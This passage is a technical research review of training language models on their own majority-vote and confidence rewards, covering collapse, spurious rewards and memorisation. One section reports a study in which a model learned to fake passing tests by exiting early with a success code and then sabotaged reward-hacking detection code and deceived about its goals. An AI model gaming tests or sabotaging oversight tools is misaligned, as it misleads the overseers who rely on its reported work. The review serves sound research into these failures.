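*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies learners whose policy affects their own rewards. A policy is "performatively stable" if it is the best policy for the rewards it brings about. It is "performatively optimal" if no other policy gets a higher reward, counting each policy's effect on the rewards. In the paper's example, a learner chooses between actions *a* and *b*. If it chooses *a* with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*, where ε is a small positive number. Always choosing *b* is stable and gives a reward of ½. Choosing *a* with probability ¼ gives a higher average reward, ½ + ε/8, but that policy isn't stable because *b* then has a higher reward than *a*.

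Under an agreement reward, a unanimous policy is both stable and optimal, because any other answer would match no others and earn almost no reward, and no policy can score above 1. This holds whether the answer is right or wrong, so neither stability nor optimality distinguishes the intended solution from a false one. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that random mixtures of policies can reach a weaker kind of stability even when rewards change abruptly, as they do when a different answer wins the vote. A mixture that is stable in this weaker sense can still be wrong.

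The theorem that fits this setting most closely comes from Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. They follow a single problem with n possible answers, each rewarded by its current probability. A second term, with strength c, pulls the policy towards giving all the answers equally often. They prove that the outcome depends on c:

- Below 1/n, almost every starting policy ends up committed to whichever answer was most common at the start.
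- Above n/(4(n − 1)), every starting policy ends up spread evenly over all the answers.
- Between those values, the starting policy decides.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28. Just below 0.10, the leading answer still ends up with about 90% of the probability. Zhang and colleagues had already shown, in a similar idealised model, that the initially most likely answer takes over. Hwang and Hwang add that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so it can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the most likely one.

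Hwang and Hwang's analysis uses exact averages, whereas real training samples a small group of answers, so chance can affect the result. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) accounts for this noise by modeling majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers. Both analyses take the possible answers to a problem as given. Hwang and Hwang's theorem also covers only one problem at a time, so it can't describe how a constant answer spreads across thousands of problems.

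In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters that the reward errors come from the policy itself. They measure reward noise as the average difference between the reward a response receives and the reward an answer key would give it. If six of 16 rollouts share a wrong answer, two are right and the other eight are scattered, a vote gives eight of the 16 the wrong reward, so the noise is 0.5. If 14 share the wrong answer and one is right, the noise is 0.94. The errors therefore grow as the model becomes more confident in its mistake, whereas most work on noisy data considers fixed labelling errors.

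Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards, separately varying the amount of noise, its direction and how closely it depended on the policy. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Tying the reward more closely to the policy strengthened good updates when the majority answer was right and bad updates when it was wrong. A moving proxy can therefore be better or worse than a fixed one, depending on how often the majority is right.

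### Consistency without the intended solution

Researchers saw similar failures before anyone trained language models on their own votes. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) examined a system that learns to convert images from one style to another without matched examples. One network turned aerial photographs into street maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs. Training required the maps to look realistic. It also required the restored photographs to match the originals, which is called cycle consistency.

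The restored photographs showed details that a street map leaves out, such as skylights on a roof. The first network had encoded these details in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern that was almost invisible to people, and the second network had learned to decode it. Small changes to the map ruined the restoration. Chu and colleagues could also make the second network produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint pattern to an unrelated map.

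The next case concerns probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model represents as true without using any labelled answers. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The probe minimised

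(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second rules out the easy solution of assigning 0.5 to both. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that a probe can get a perfect loss under this formula without detecting truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words. If the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for even questions, and the reverse for odd ones, its loss is zero. A real probe can only use features that it can read from the activations, but these can also be irrelevant to truth. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed", to each prompt, probes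 often learned to detect the word instead of the answer.

Training on votes most closely resembles pseudo-labelling in image classification, in which a network learns from a few labelled images, predicts labels for many unlabelled ones, and then trains on its own predictions. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2020) found that the network overfits to its own wrong labels and becomes more confident in them, which they call confirmation bias. They reduced the problem by training on blends of two images and their labels, and by including a minimum number of images with true labels in every batch. They also added a penalty against assigning every image to the same class, because early in training a network can lower its loss that way, much as a model trained on votes can earn reward by answering 1 to every mathematics problem.

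In all three cases, many solutions satisfied the training objective, and something else determined which one training produced. The deciding factor was the ease of hiding information in fine detail for the image translators, the most prominent feature in the activations for the probes, and the network's early mistakes for pseudo-labelling.

The hidden pattern in the maps carried real information about each photograph, so the translators achieved consistency by doing part of the work in an unintended way, whereas a constant answer contains no information about the problem. The probes also differ because the language model underneath them stays fixed. A probe can settle on the wrong feature without making that feature more prominent for the next round. Pseudo-labelling does have that feedback, and it differs from voting mainly because the image classifier keeps some correct labels that constrain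 it.

### Whether learned hacks spread

A model that learns to exploit one reward might also behave worse elsewhere. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can teach a model a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One hack ended the program early with a success code, so the tests appeared to pass.

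Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more on unrelated tests, including tests of whether it would cooperate with malicious users or deceive people about its goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it look normal in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable largely stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, even though the model kept using the hacks. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came from learning to do something the model treated as forbidden.

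The hacks in Anthropic's study were recognisable as cheating, and how the training prompt described them made a large difference. The study did not test agreement rewards. A model trained on its own votes can come to agree with itself on wrong answers without producing a response that looks like cheating, as when it works out 68.4 grams correctly and then writes 0. Whether this kind of training also changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks is an open question.

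## What happens when a model is trained for a long time on its own majority answers?

In long runs of this kind of training, accuracy usually rises for a while, often as fast as it would with real answers, and then falls. Shafayat and colleagues applied Self-Rewarded Training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of human-written problems: DAPO, the easier MATH-12K, and the AIME questions from 1983 to 2023. For comparison, they also trained the model on each collection with the real answers. They tested the trained models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC, another American school competition, averaging accuracy over 32 attempts at each question.

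On DAPO, the model trained on majority votes at first kept pace with the model trained on real answers. Its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed on all three tests, while the other model kept improving. As accuracy fell, the agreement reward and the KL divergence both jumped. The weak KL penalty did little to restrain the divergence.

The model's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choice of words is, also rose sharply, even though the model had settled on a single answer. The vote counts only what is in the answer box, so the reward did nothing to keep the rest of the response sensible.

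Accuracy started to fall before the model had seen any question twice, since each step used 16 questions and one pass through DAPO's 17,398 questions takes about 1,090 steps. Repeated votes on the same question, which Theorem 1 describes, therefore can't have started the decline. The damage must have carried over from some questions to others.

The same method did not collapse on the other two collections. On MATH-12K, voting produced about the same gains as real answers, including on the MATH-500 benchmark. On the old AIME questions, voting matched or beat real answers over ten passes. Shafayat and colleagues then repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model with twice as many parameters. Training stayed stable on MATH-12K, gave mixed results on the AIME questions and collapsed on DAPO.

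Zhang and colleagues also saw performance collapse when they trained on majority votes.

### Changing the settings

He and colleagues examined whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO questions and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early on, training with majority votes matched or beat training with real answers on all three tests. With further training, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

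They also tracked "reward accuracy", which is how often the vote gives a response the same reward as an answer key would. This can fall even if the majority answers get no worse. Suppose three of eight rollouts share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. The vote wrongly rewards the first three and wrongly denies the right one a reward, but it correctly gives the other four nothing, so reward accuracy is 50%. If all eight later agree on the same wrong answer, the vote wrongly rewards all of them and reward accuracy falls to zero, even though the majority answer was already wrong before.

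He and colleagues varied four settings:

- the temperature, which controls how random the sampled responses are
- the strength of the KL penalty
- the number of rollouts per question
- the mini-batch size, which determines how many updates the model makes from each batch of responses

Mini-batch size and the number of rollouts mattered most. Small mini-batches sped up the collapse, as one would expect when the model makes more updates from the same responses. Using 32 rollouts instead of eight also sped it up, even though a larger vote is better at identifying the model's most common answer. This may be because a small vote sometimes produces a different winner by chance, which slows the growth of the leading answer.

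Nearly all the settings eventually led to a decline. When He and colleagues combined the most stable choices in one long run, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. By then it had trained on almost 70,000 questions, counting repeats, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trained on only about 19,000 by the end of its 1,200 steps. Step counts from different studies are therefore a poor guide to which model lasted longer.

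### Three ways to fail

The same experiments compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, each with its own tuned settings. In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in a response, and πₜ is the model's distribution over possible tokens at position t, given everything before it. pₜ is the probability that πₜ assigns to token t, and Hₜ is the entropy of πₜ, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token. U is a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

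| Reward | Formula | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer matches the majority, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | average of KL(U ‖ πₜ) over the T tokens | Gradual decline |
| Probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T | Very short responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | average of log pₜ over the T tokens | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | minus the average of Hₜ over the T tokens | Repetition |

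The probability reward multiplies token probabilities, which are below 1, so every extra token lowers it. A 500-token response with a geometric average probability of 0.99 per token scores about 0.007. A 20-token response with a lower average of 0.9 scores about 0.12, or 18 times as much. Training on this reward therefore removes the reasoning steps the model needs to solve hard problems.

The two entropy rewards average over tokens instead, so a longer response doesn't automatically score lower. But a model can raise the average by adding predictable tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning have an average log-probability of −0.5, which is also the trajectory-level reward. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 900 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the reward rises to about −0.06, even though the answer hasn't changed. Token-level entropy has the same weakness, because once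 a phrase has repeated a few times, the next token is almost certain.

He and colleagues suggest fixing the probability reward by using the geometric mean or the average log-probability, so that it no longer penalizes longer responses. But the average log-probability is the trajectory-level reward in the table, and the geometric mean ranks responses in the same order. The fix would therefore probably replace very short responses with repetitive ones.

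Majority voting avoids both problems because it rewards only the final answer, so short or repetitive responses earn no extra reward. He et al. found that accuracy under voting declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

They found the same for self-certainty, but the formula explains this less well. They argue that comparing each prediction with a uniform distribution is a less aggressive form of sharpening than maximising probability directly. But self-certainty is also an average over tokens and is high wherever the next word is easy to predict, so repetition should raise it too.

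Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty led to collapse with every model and subject they tried. He and colleagues compared the five rewards over a single pass, while Rahman and colleagues trained for longer, so the two results are compatible if self-certainty fails later than the other confidence rewards. In that case, a one-pass comparison shows which reward lasts longest, but not that any of them is safe.

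### What happens to individual problems

A benchmark average can't show whether training taught the model to solve new problems or only made it more consistent on those it could already solve. To find out, He and colleagues picked 25 random problems from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each. Each copy was trained on its problem 100 times, with eight rollouts each time. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, so this experiment tests a confidence reward, not majority voting.

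They checked each copy by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives one fixed response. They also recorded whether the highest-reward rollout was correct. For 22 of the 25 problems, training never changed whether the greedy answer was right, and only made the model more confident in its initial answer.

In two of the other three cases, a wrong answer became right. The highest-reward rollout for those problems was correct most of the time, even though the greedy answer was not, so training moved the model towards the correct solution. In the third case, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong, and a right answer became wrong, so the net gain from training was one problem.

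He and colleagues conclude that training amplifies what a model already favours instead of correcting it. The result supports this for problems trained alone, but the sample is small. Three changes out of 25 is 12%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 31%. Each copy of the model also trained on only one problem, so the experiment could not show the kind of spread between problems that seems to have ruined the DAPO run.

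Sharpening can still raise a benchmark score considerably without changing any greedy answer. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. On four of them, the right answer is the model's most common one and appears in half its attempts. On the other six, the right answer appears in 20% of attempts, but a wrong answer is more common. Average accuracy is 32%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 100% on the first four problems and falls to zero on the other six, for an average of 40%.

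The score has risen by eight percentage points, although the model has become worse at six problems out of ten and hasn't learned to solve any new ones. If the greedy answer is also the most common one, greedy decoding would get the same four problems right before and after training. The average also doesn't show that the model can no longer solve the six hard problems even with repeated sampling. Before training, 20 responses to one of them would almost certainly have included a correct one.

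### Which models last longest

The same kind of reward produced very different results in experiments with other models. He et al. trained four more models on DAPO with majority-vote rewards. Rahman et al. compared models on mathematics and science questions.

| Model | Questions | Result with majority voting | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-12K | About equal to real answers | Shafayat and colleagues |
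| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | Early gains, then collapse | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-12K | Stable | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | DAPO | Collapse | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DAPO | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 | He and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO | Reward accuracy above 80% throughout | He and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DAPO | Collapse by step 40 | He and colleagues |
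| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | DAPO | Early gains, then collapse | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics and science | Improvement | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Early gains, then collapse after 500 steps | Rahman and colleagues |

Size doesn't explain these differences. Llama-3.1-8B failed almost immediately, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model lasted its whole run. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments on science questions, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved while the larger Qwen2.5-3B collapsed.

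Training before the reinforcement learning seems to matter more. The Tulu model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that has also learned from example responses, lasted longer than the original. DeepSeek produced its distilled model by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on reasoning written by the much larger R1. He and colleagues present Qwen2.5-1.5B as the model before this training, but the two models also differ in how much mathematics they saw in pretraining.

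Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only the model specialised in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The other models failed entirely, except for Qwen2.5-3B, which improved temporarily. A model that already knows the subject well has more correct majorities, which make the early updates more useful. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved on science. Perhaps long practice at calculation helps with science questions too, or perhaps this model would have collapsed later.

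Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up answering 1 to every DAPO problem, the hardest questions, even though it is a mathematics model with several times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

He and colleagues also measured how long seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families lasted under the same settings, chosen to cause collapse quickly. Reward accuracy fell below 1% after 14 steps in the first model to collapse and 195 in the last. Changing the mini-batch size or the number of rollouts shifted these times but left the order of the models fairly stable. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with real answers. This is good evidence that the timing depends partly on the model, not just on poorly chosen settings.

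### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. argue that collapse is a fundamental limit of intrinsic rewards. In their view, training works while the model's confidence matches what is correct, and collapse is inevitable once it no longer does. They base this on Theorem 1, the five rewards that all eventually failed, and the long run that collapsed despite the most stable settings.

The theorem assumes that each question keeps its first majority answer, so it doesn't predict this kind of collapse. The claim that collapse is inevitable therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

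Those experiments cover many settings but few combinations of model and data. The long run used one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and one collection of hard questions. In the same study, the distilled model did not collapse on that collection, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable when He and colleagues trained it on 128 questions or fewer.

He and colleagues could reply that confidence and correctness happened to match in the stable cases. That is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test. If collapse is the only sign that confidence and correctness no longer match, then saying that collapse follows a mismatch is circular. Testing the claim would require measuring something before training, such as the share of majority answers that are correct, and predicting when each model will fail.

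Shafayat and colleagues kept the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but trained it on only the easiest third of the DAPO questions. In one version, they ranked questions by how often the model answered correctly, and in another by the share of its answers that matched the majority. Accuracy had not collapsed in either version after three passes through the data. Qwen3-14B-Base also stayed stable on these subsets.

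The runs on the easy questions made three passes through a third of DAPO, which takes about 1,090 steps, the same as one pass through the full dataset. However, the model saw fewer different questions and saw each one three times. The questions' difficulty is more likely the main reason for the stability than their smaller number, since He et al. saw collapse with as few as 512 questions, although they used a different model.

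A run may look stable only because it was too short to show collapse. Shafayat and colleagues warn that more training could still cause collapse on the easy questions, where the average reward quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there. At that level most rollouts agree and the updates are small, but the remaining disagreements still change the model. In experiments by He and colleagues, the most stable run took four passes to fail, so three passes on the easy questions can't rule out a later failure.

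Training can in principle stay stable permanently, because majority voting stops changing a model once its rollouts agree on every training question. The outcome depends on whether the model reaches that agreement with mostly correct answers before a shortcut such as "always answer 1" takes over. This is more likely with easy questions and a well-prepared model, because the majority answer is then correct on most questions from the start, and a constant answer could become the majority on only a few. On DAPO, most of the models in these studies didn't reach such agreement before a shortcut took over.

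## Why does training on wrong majority answers often help at first?

Training a model on its own majority votes often recovers most of the gain from training on real answers, even though the votes add no outside information about the questions. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), Wilson, Huang and Huang calculated the share recovered in six earlier experiments that tested models on questions not used in training. That share ranged from 55% to 100% and averaged about 82%.

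Lock-in can't fully explain the early gains, because it would leave accuracy on the training questions no higher than that of the original majority votes. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a small set of competition questions using its own majority votes. Afterwards, the model answered those questions correctly in 68.1% of single attempts. The original model's majority answers were right only 50.8% of the time, even with 1,024 attempts per question, so training on some questions must have helped with others.

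*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, repeats the common explanation that most rewards can be correct even when most majority answers are wrong, because wrong answers that differ from the majority's rightly earn nothing. When Zuo and colleagues began training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. However, when the majority is wrong, the vote still reinforces only wrong responses.

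### Adding up many prompts

Wilson and colleagues argue that the whole batch matters more than the individual prompt. Each update sums the contributions of many prompts and applies the total to one shared set of parameters, so a wrong label does lasting damage only if the other prompts' contributions don't cancel its error.

On two Qwen3 models trained with batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own contribution made up between 0.09% and 0.38% of the measured change in the model's output on that prompt. The share was 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64 prompts. These percentages understate the contribution because the measure grows with the square of the distance moved. Taking square roots puts a prompt's own push at about 3% to 9% of the whole batch's, which is still small enough for the other prompts to outweigh it.

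Errors can cancel each other. Suppose a batch has 100 prompts, 60 with right labels and 40 with wrong ones. A right label on any prompt moves the model one unit east, the useful direction, while a wrong label moves it three units north or south, depending on the mistake.

The 60 correctly labelled prompts move the model 60 units east, and each of the 40 errors moves it 3 units north or south. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, leaving a typical total of 3 × √40, or about 19 units north or south. The update then points about 18° away from east. With 10,000 prompts and the same error rate, the angle would be less than 2°. But if all 40 errors point north, they add up to 120 units and the update points 63° away from east. A larger batch with the same error rate would not reduce that angle.

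Wilson and colleagues describe the difference between the two updates in terms of shrinkage and misdirection:

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_key + E⊥

G_key is the update from real answers, and G_vote is the update from majority answers. The shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the useful movement that is missing from G_vote. The misdirection, E⊥, is the part of G_vote at right angles to G_key. In the example, β is 0.4 because G_vote moves the model 60 units east instead of 100.

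Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, so misdirection is the bigger concern. If R⊥ is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of G_key, then

R⊥² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of prompts, and ε is the fraction with wrong labels. s_e is the typical size of a wrong label's sideways error, and s_g is the typical size of a prompt's contribution under the right label. ρ_e measures how closely the errors line up with each other across prompts, and ρ_g measures the same for the correct contributions. Both range from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones.

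Misdirection depends on how common and how large the errors are, and how closely they align with one another, relative to the useful contributions. In the example, where ε = 0.4, s_e/s_g = 3, B = 100 and ρ_g = 1, R⊥ is 0.19 if the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) and 1.2 if they are identical (ρ_e = 1).

As the batch grows, R⊥ shrinks towards zero if ρ_e is zero, whatever the error rate. If ρ_e is positive, R⊥ instead levels off at ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

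### How closely the updates agree

Useful contributions line up much less in practice than in the example. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between two prompts' contributions under real answers was 0.022 when the majority was right and 0.007 when it was wrong. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions.) The voting errors' average cosine was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the shared direction began to dominate at batch sizes of 37 to 66 prompts in three models.

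They then compared the total updates on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Even two updates from real answers had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they came from different prompts, so a raw comparison would understate how well voting works. To correct for this noise, they divided the cosine between the vote and answer-key updates by the geometric mean of each type's agreement with itself. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives

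0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) ≈ 0.997

The corrected cosine was within about 0.01 of 1 on every model, so with enough prompts, the vote and the answer key would have moved these models in almost exactly the same direction. In a single batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, however, the two updates were about 22° apart.

These comparisons left out prompts where an answer key produces no update. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch of 256 prompts, this excluded 92 prompts for which none of the 16 rollouts was right. Majority voting still trains the model on such prompts. Including them raised R⊥ from 0.43 to 0.75, but the corrected cosine was still 0.985. The hardest questions therefore add a lot of movement that an answer key would not produce, but at the start of training this movement mostly had no common direction.

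Another test changed some of the rewards from real answers, either at random or according to a rule. The rule took rewards away from the longest correct responses and gave them to the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the corrected cosine between the altered and unaltered updates for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Rewards changed | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
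| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random changes at rate ε multiply the expected update by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. At a 30% rate, 40% of the expected update remains, and at 50% none does. The length rule affects every prompt in a similar way, so its errors add up, and at 30% the update points slightly away from the right direction.

Full training runs broadly support the calculation for random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. At 50%, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

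### What a wrong label can still teach

Cancellation explains why misdirection is small, but it doesn't explain why shrinkage is also small. In the example, wrong labels contribute nothing useful, so the update loses 40% of its eastward movement. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch, 76 of the 164 prompts in the comparison had wrong majority answers, yet β was −0.055, which means the vote moved the model slightly further in the useful direction than the real answers did. The wrongly labelled prompts must therefore have pushed the model in that direction too.

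In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on questions where the original model's majority answer was wrong, rewarding responses only for matching those wrong answers. Its MATH-500 score rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct answers.

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, many wrong answers are close to the right one, so rewarding them reinforces mostly sound reasoning. Second, a response must end in a readable answer to earn a reward, which teaches the model to finish its work and put the answer in the expected place. Both effects are similar across prompts, so they add up, while the specific mistakes differ and cancel out.

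He and colleagues found a similar benefit with only 32 questions. They chose DAPO questions where the majority answer from 64 attempts by Qwen3-1.7B-Base was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, votes among eight rollouts produced one or two right labels in a few early steps and none after step 100. Agreement rose towards its maximum, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

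The labels' errors can cancel very little here. For the same model, Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.0079 between contributions from real answers. If all 32 labels are wrong and their errors are unrelated, the formula gives R⊥ ≈ 0.9 · s_e/s_g, so misdirection would be about as large as the useful signal if the two kinds of contribution were similar in size. Each step also used the same 32 questions, so later steps added no new errors to cancel the old ones.

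With a single question, there is nothing to cancel. He and colleagues also applied their single-problem training, which rewards confidence, to six MATH-500 problems where the highest-scoring response was usually wrong. The models still learned to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong. Something in those wrong responses must have been useful elsewhere, such as a more consistent way of working or presenting answers. The experiment doesn't show which, and two test problems are too few to tell how often this happens.

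In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also review, a model whose training labels were all its own wrong answers still had an average accuracy 9.8 points lower on five mathematics benchmarks than one trained on correct labels. It was also less likely than the original model to find a right answer in several attempts.

### Why a few questions can be safer than many

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random DAPO subsets of six sizes, from 32 to 16,384 questions. Every run made 600 updates with 32 questions each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions, but reward and accuracy diverged with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions using three random seeds, none of the 32-question runs collapsed and all of the 512-question runs did.

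One hypothesis is that small datasets cause local overfitting, in which the model memorises answers to a few questions without changing its general behaviour. With 32 questions, the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 after 600 updates, and with 512 questions it was about twice that.

This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' advice to use fresh and varied prompts because errors may build up when a model sees the same questions repeatedly. In the 32-question runs, the model saw every question 600 times. But the errors stop building up once the rollouts agree on every question, and Shafayat and colleagues suspect that their own stable run on 30 questions reached that point early.

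The two findings therefore apply to different stages of training. Varied prompts make each early update more accurate, whereas a small set of prompts limits how far the model can go wrong. He et al. recommend agreement rewards mainly for small, specific sets of questions. When they trained the same model on the 40 AMC 2023 questions, it stayed stable and also improved on AIME 2024.

### Is the model learning mathematics?

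A cosine of 1 shows that training on votes and training on real answers change a model in the same direction, but not that either improves its reasoning. Both could mainly teach it to use a familiar format or recall answers it had seen before.

Some of the early gain comes from format. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with real answers, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. That change alone would have raised accuracy by a factor of about 1.26. In the run trained on majority votes, single-attempt accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems doubled by step 20, from 18.5% to 37.4%. Readable answers probably explain part of this gain, but not most of it.

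A few questions can also produce most of the early improvement when the labels are right. Rahman and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score by 29.7 points with eight mathematics questions, and a run with 2,048 questions had done no better by the same training step. Eight science questions raised the score by 25.3 points. The model can't have learned much mathematics from eight science questions, so most of that gain must have come from making better use of abilities it already had. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 10.8 points from eight mathematics questions.

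Random rewards are an even stronger test, because they contain no information about the answers. When Shao and colleagues rewarded each response with probability one half, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500. It gained 27.1 points when trained on majority answers from the original model, only 5.7 more than with random rewards.

Much of this gain came from the model writing Python code more often, a change that all the faulty rewards produced. The original model wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run it. It was right about 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat simple improvements to the prompt before researchers credit it with better reasoning.

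Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits large changes within an update. Clipping can favour responses that were already likely, even when the rewards average out. Without it, the model's accuracy drifted up or down by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved.

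Shao and colleagues found that the same rewards usually failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) complicates this finding with experiments that replaced the questions with meaningless tokens. The results of random-reward training depended heavily on whether the tokens came with instructions for solving a mathematics problem, and this was true of versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. The instructions may be enough to bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

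Random rewards can't fully explain why majority voting helps. Wilson and colleagues found that a random reward had no consistent direction, while the vote pointed the same way as the answer key. Their calculation excluded clipping, so clipping can't have caused this agreement. Voting has also worked on some Llama models. In one of the six experiments Wilson and colleagues collected, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MATH-500 score from 52.7% to 58.5%, compared with 59.0% for training on real answers.

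### The problem of memorised tests

Another possibility is that training helps Qwen models recall test answers from their pretraining data. Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then made new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these, while random and incorrect rewards gave unstable results.

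Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After training with incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, but the full text became less predictable. Parts of layers 18 to 20 seemed to trigger the recall. Restoring the original weights in those parts reduced accuracy from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 problems that the model had apparently memorised, but had almost no effect on problems it could already solve.

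This evidence is weakened because they counted a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen through genuine learning. In a more selective test, they suppressed the suspected recall mechanism only when a detector found signs of memorisation. The model still solved 85% of the MATH-500 problems that it had got right only after training.

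On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as an uncontaminated test, accuracy rose only slightly, and it rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that the model was learning to present its solutions better. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues also say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

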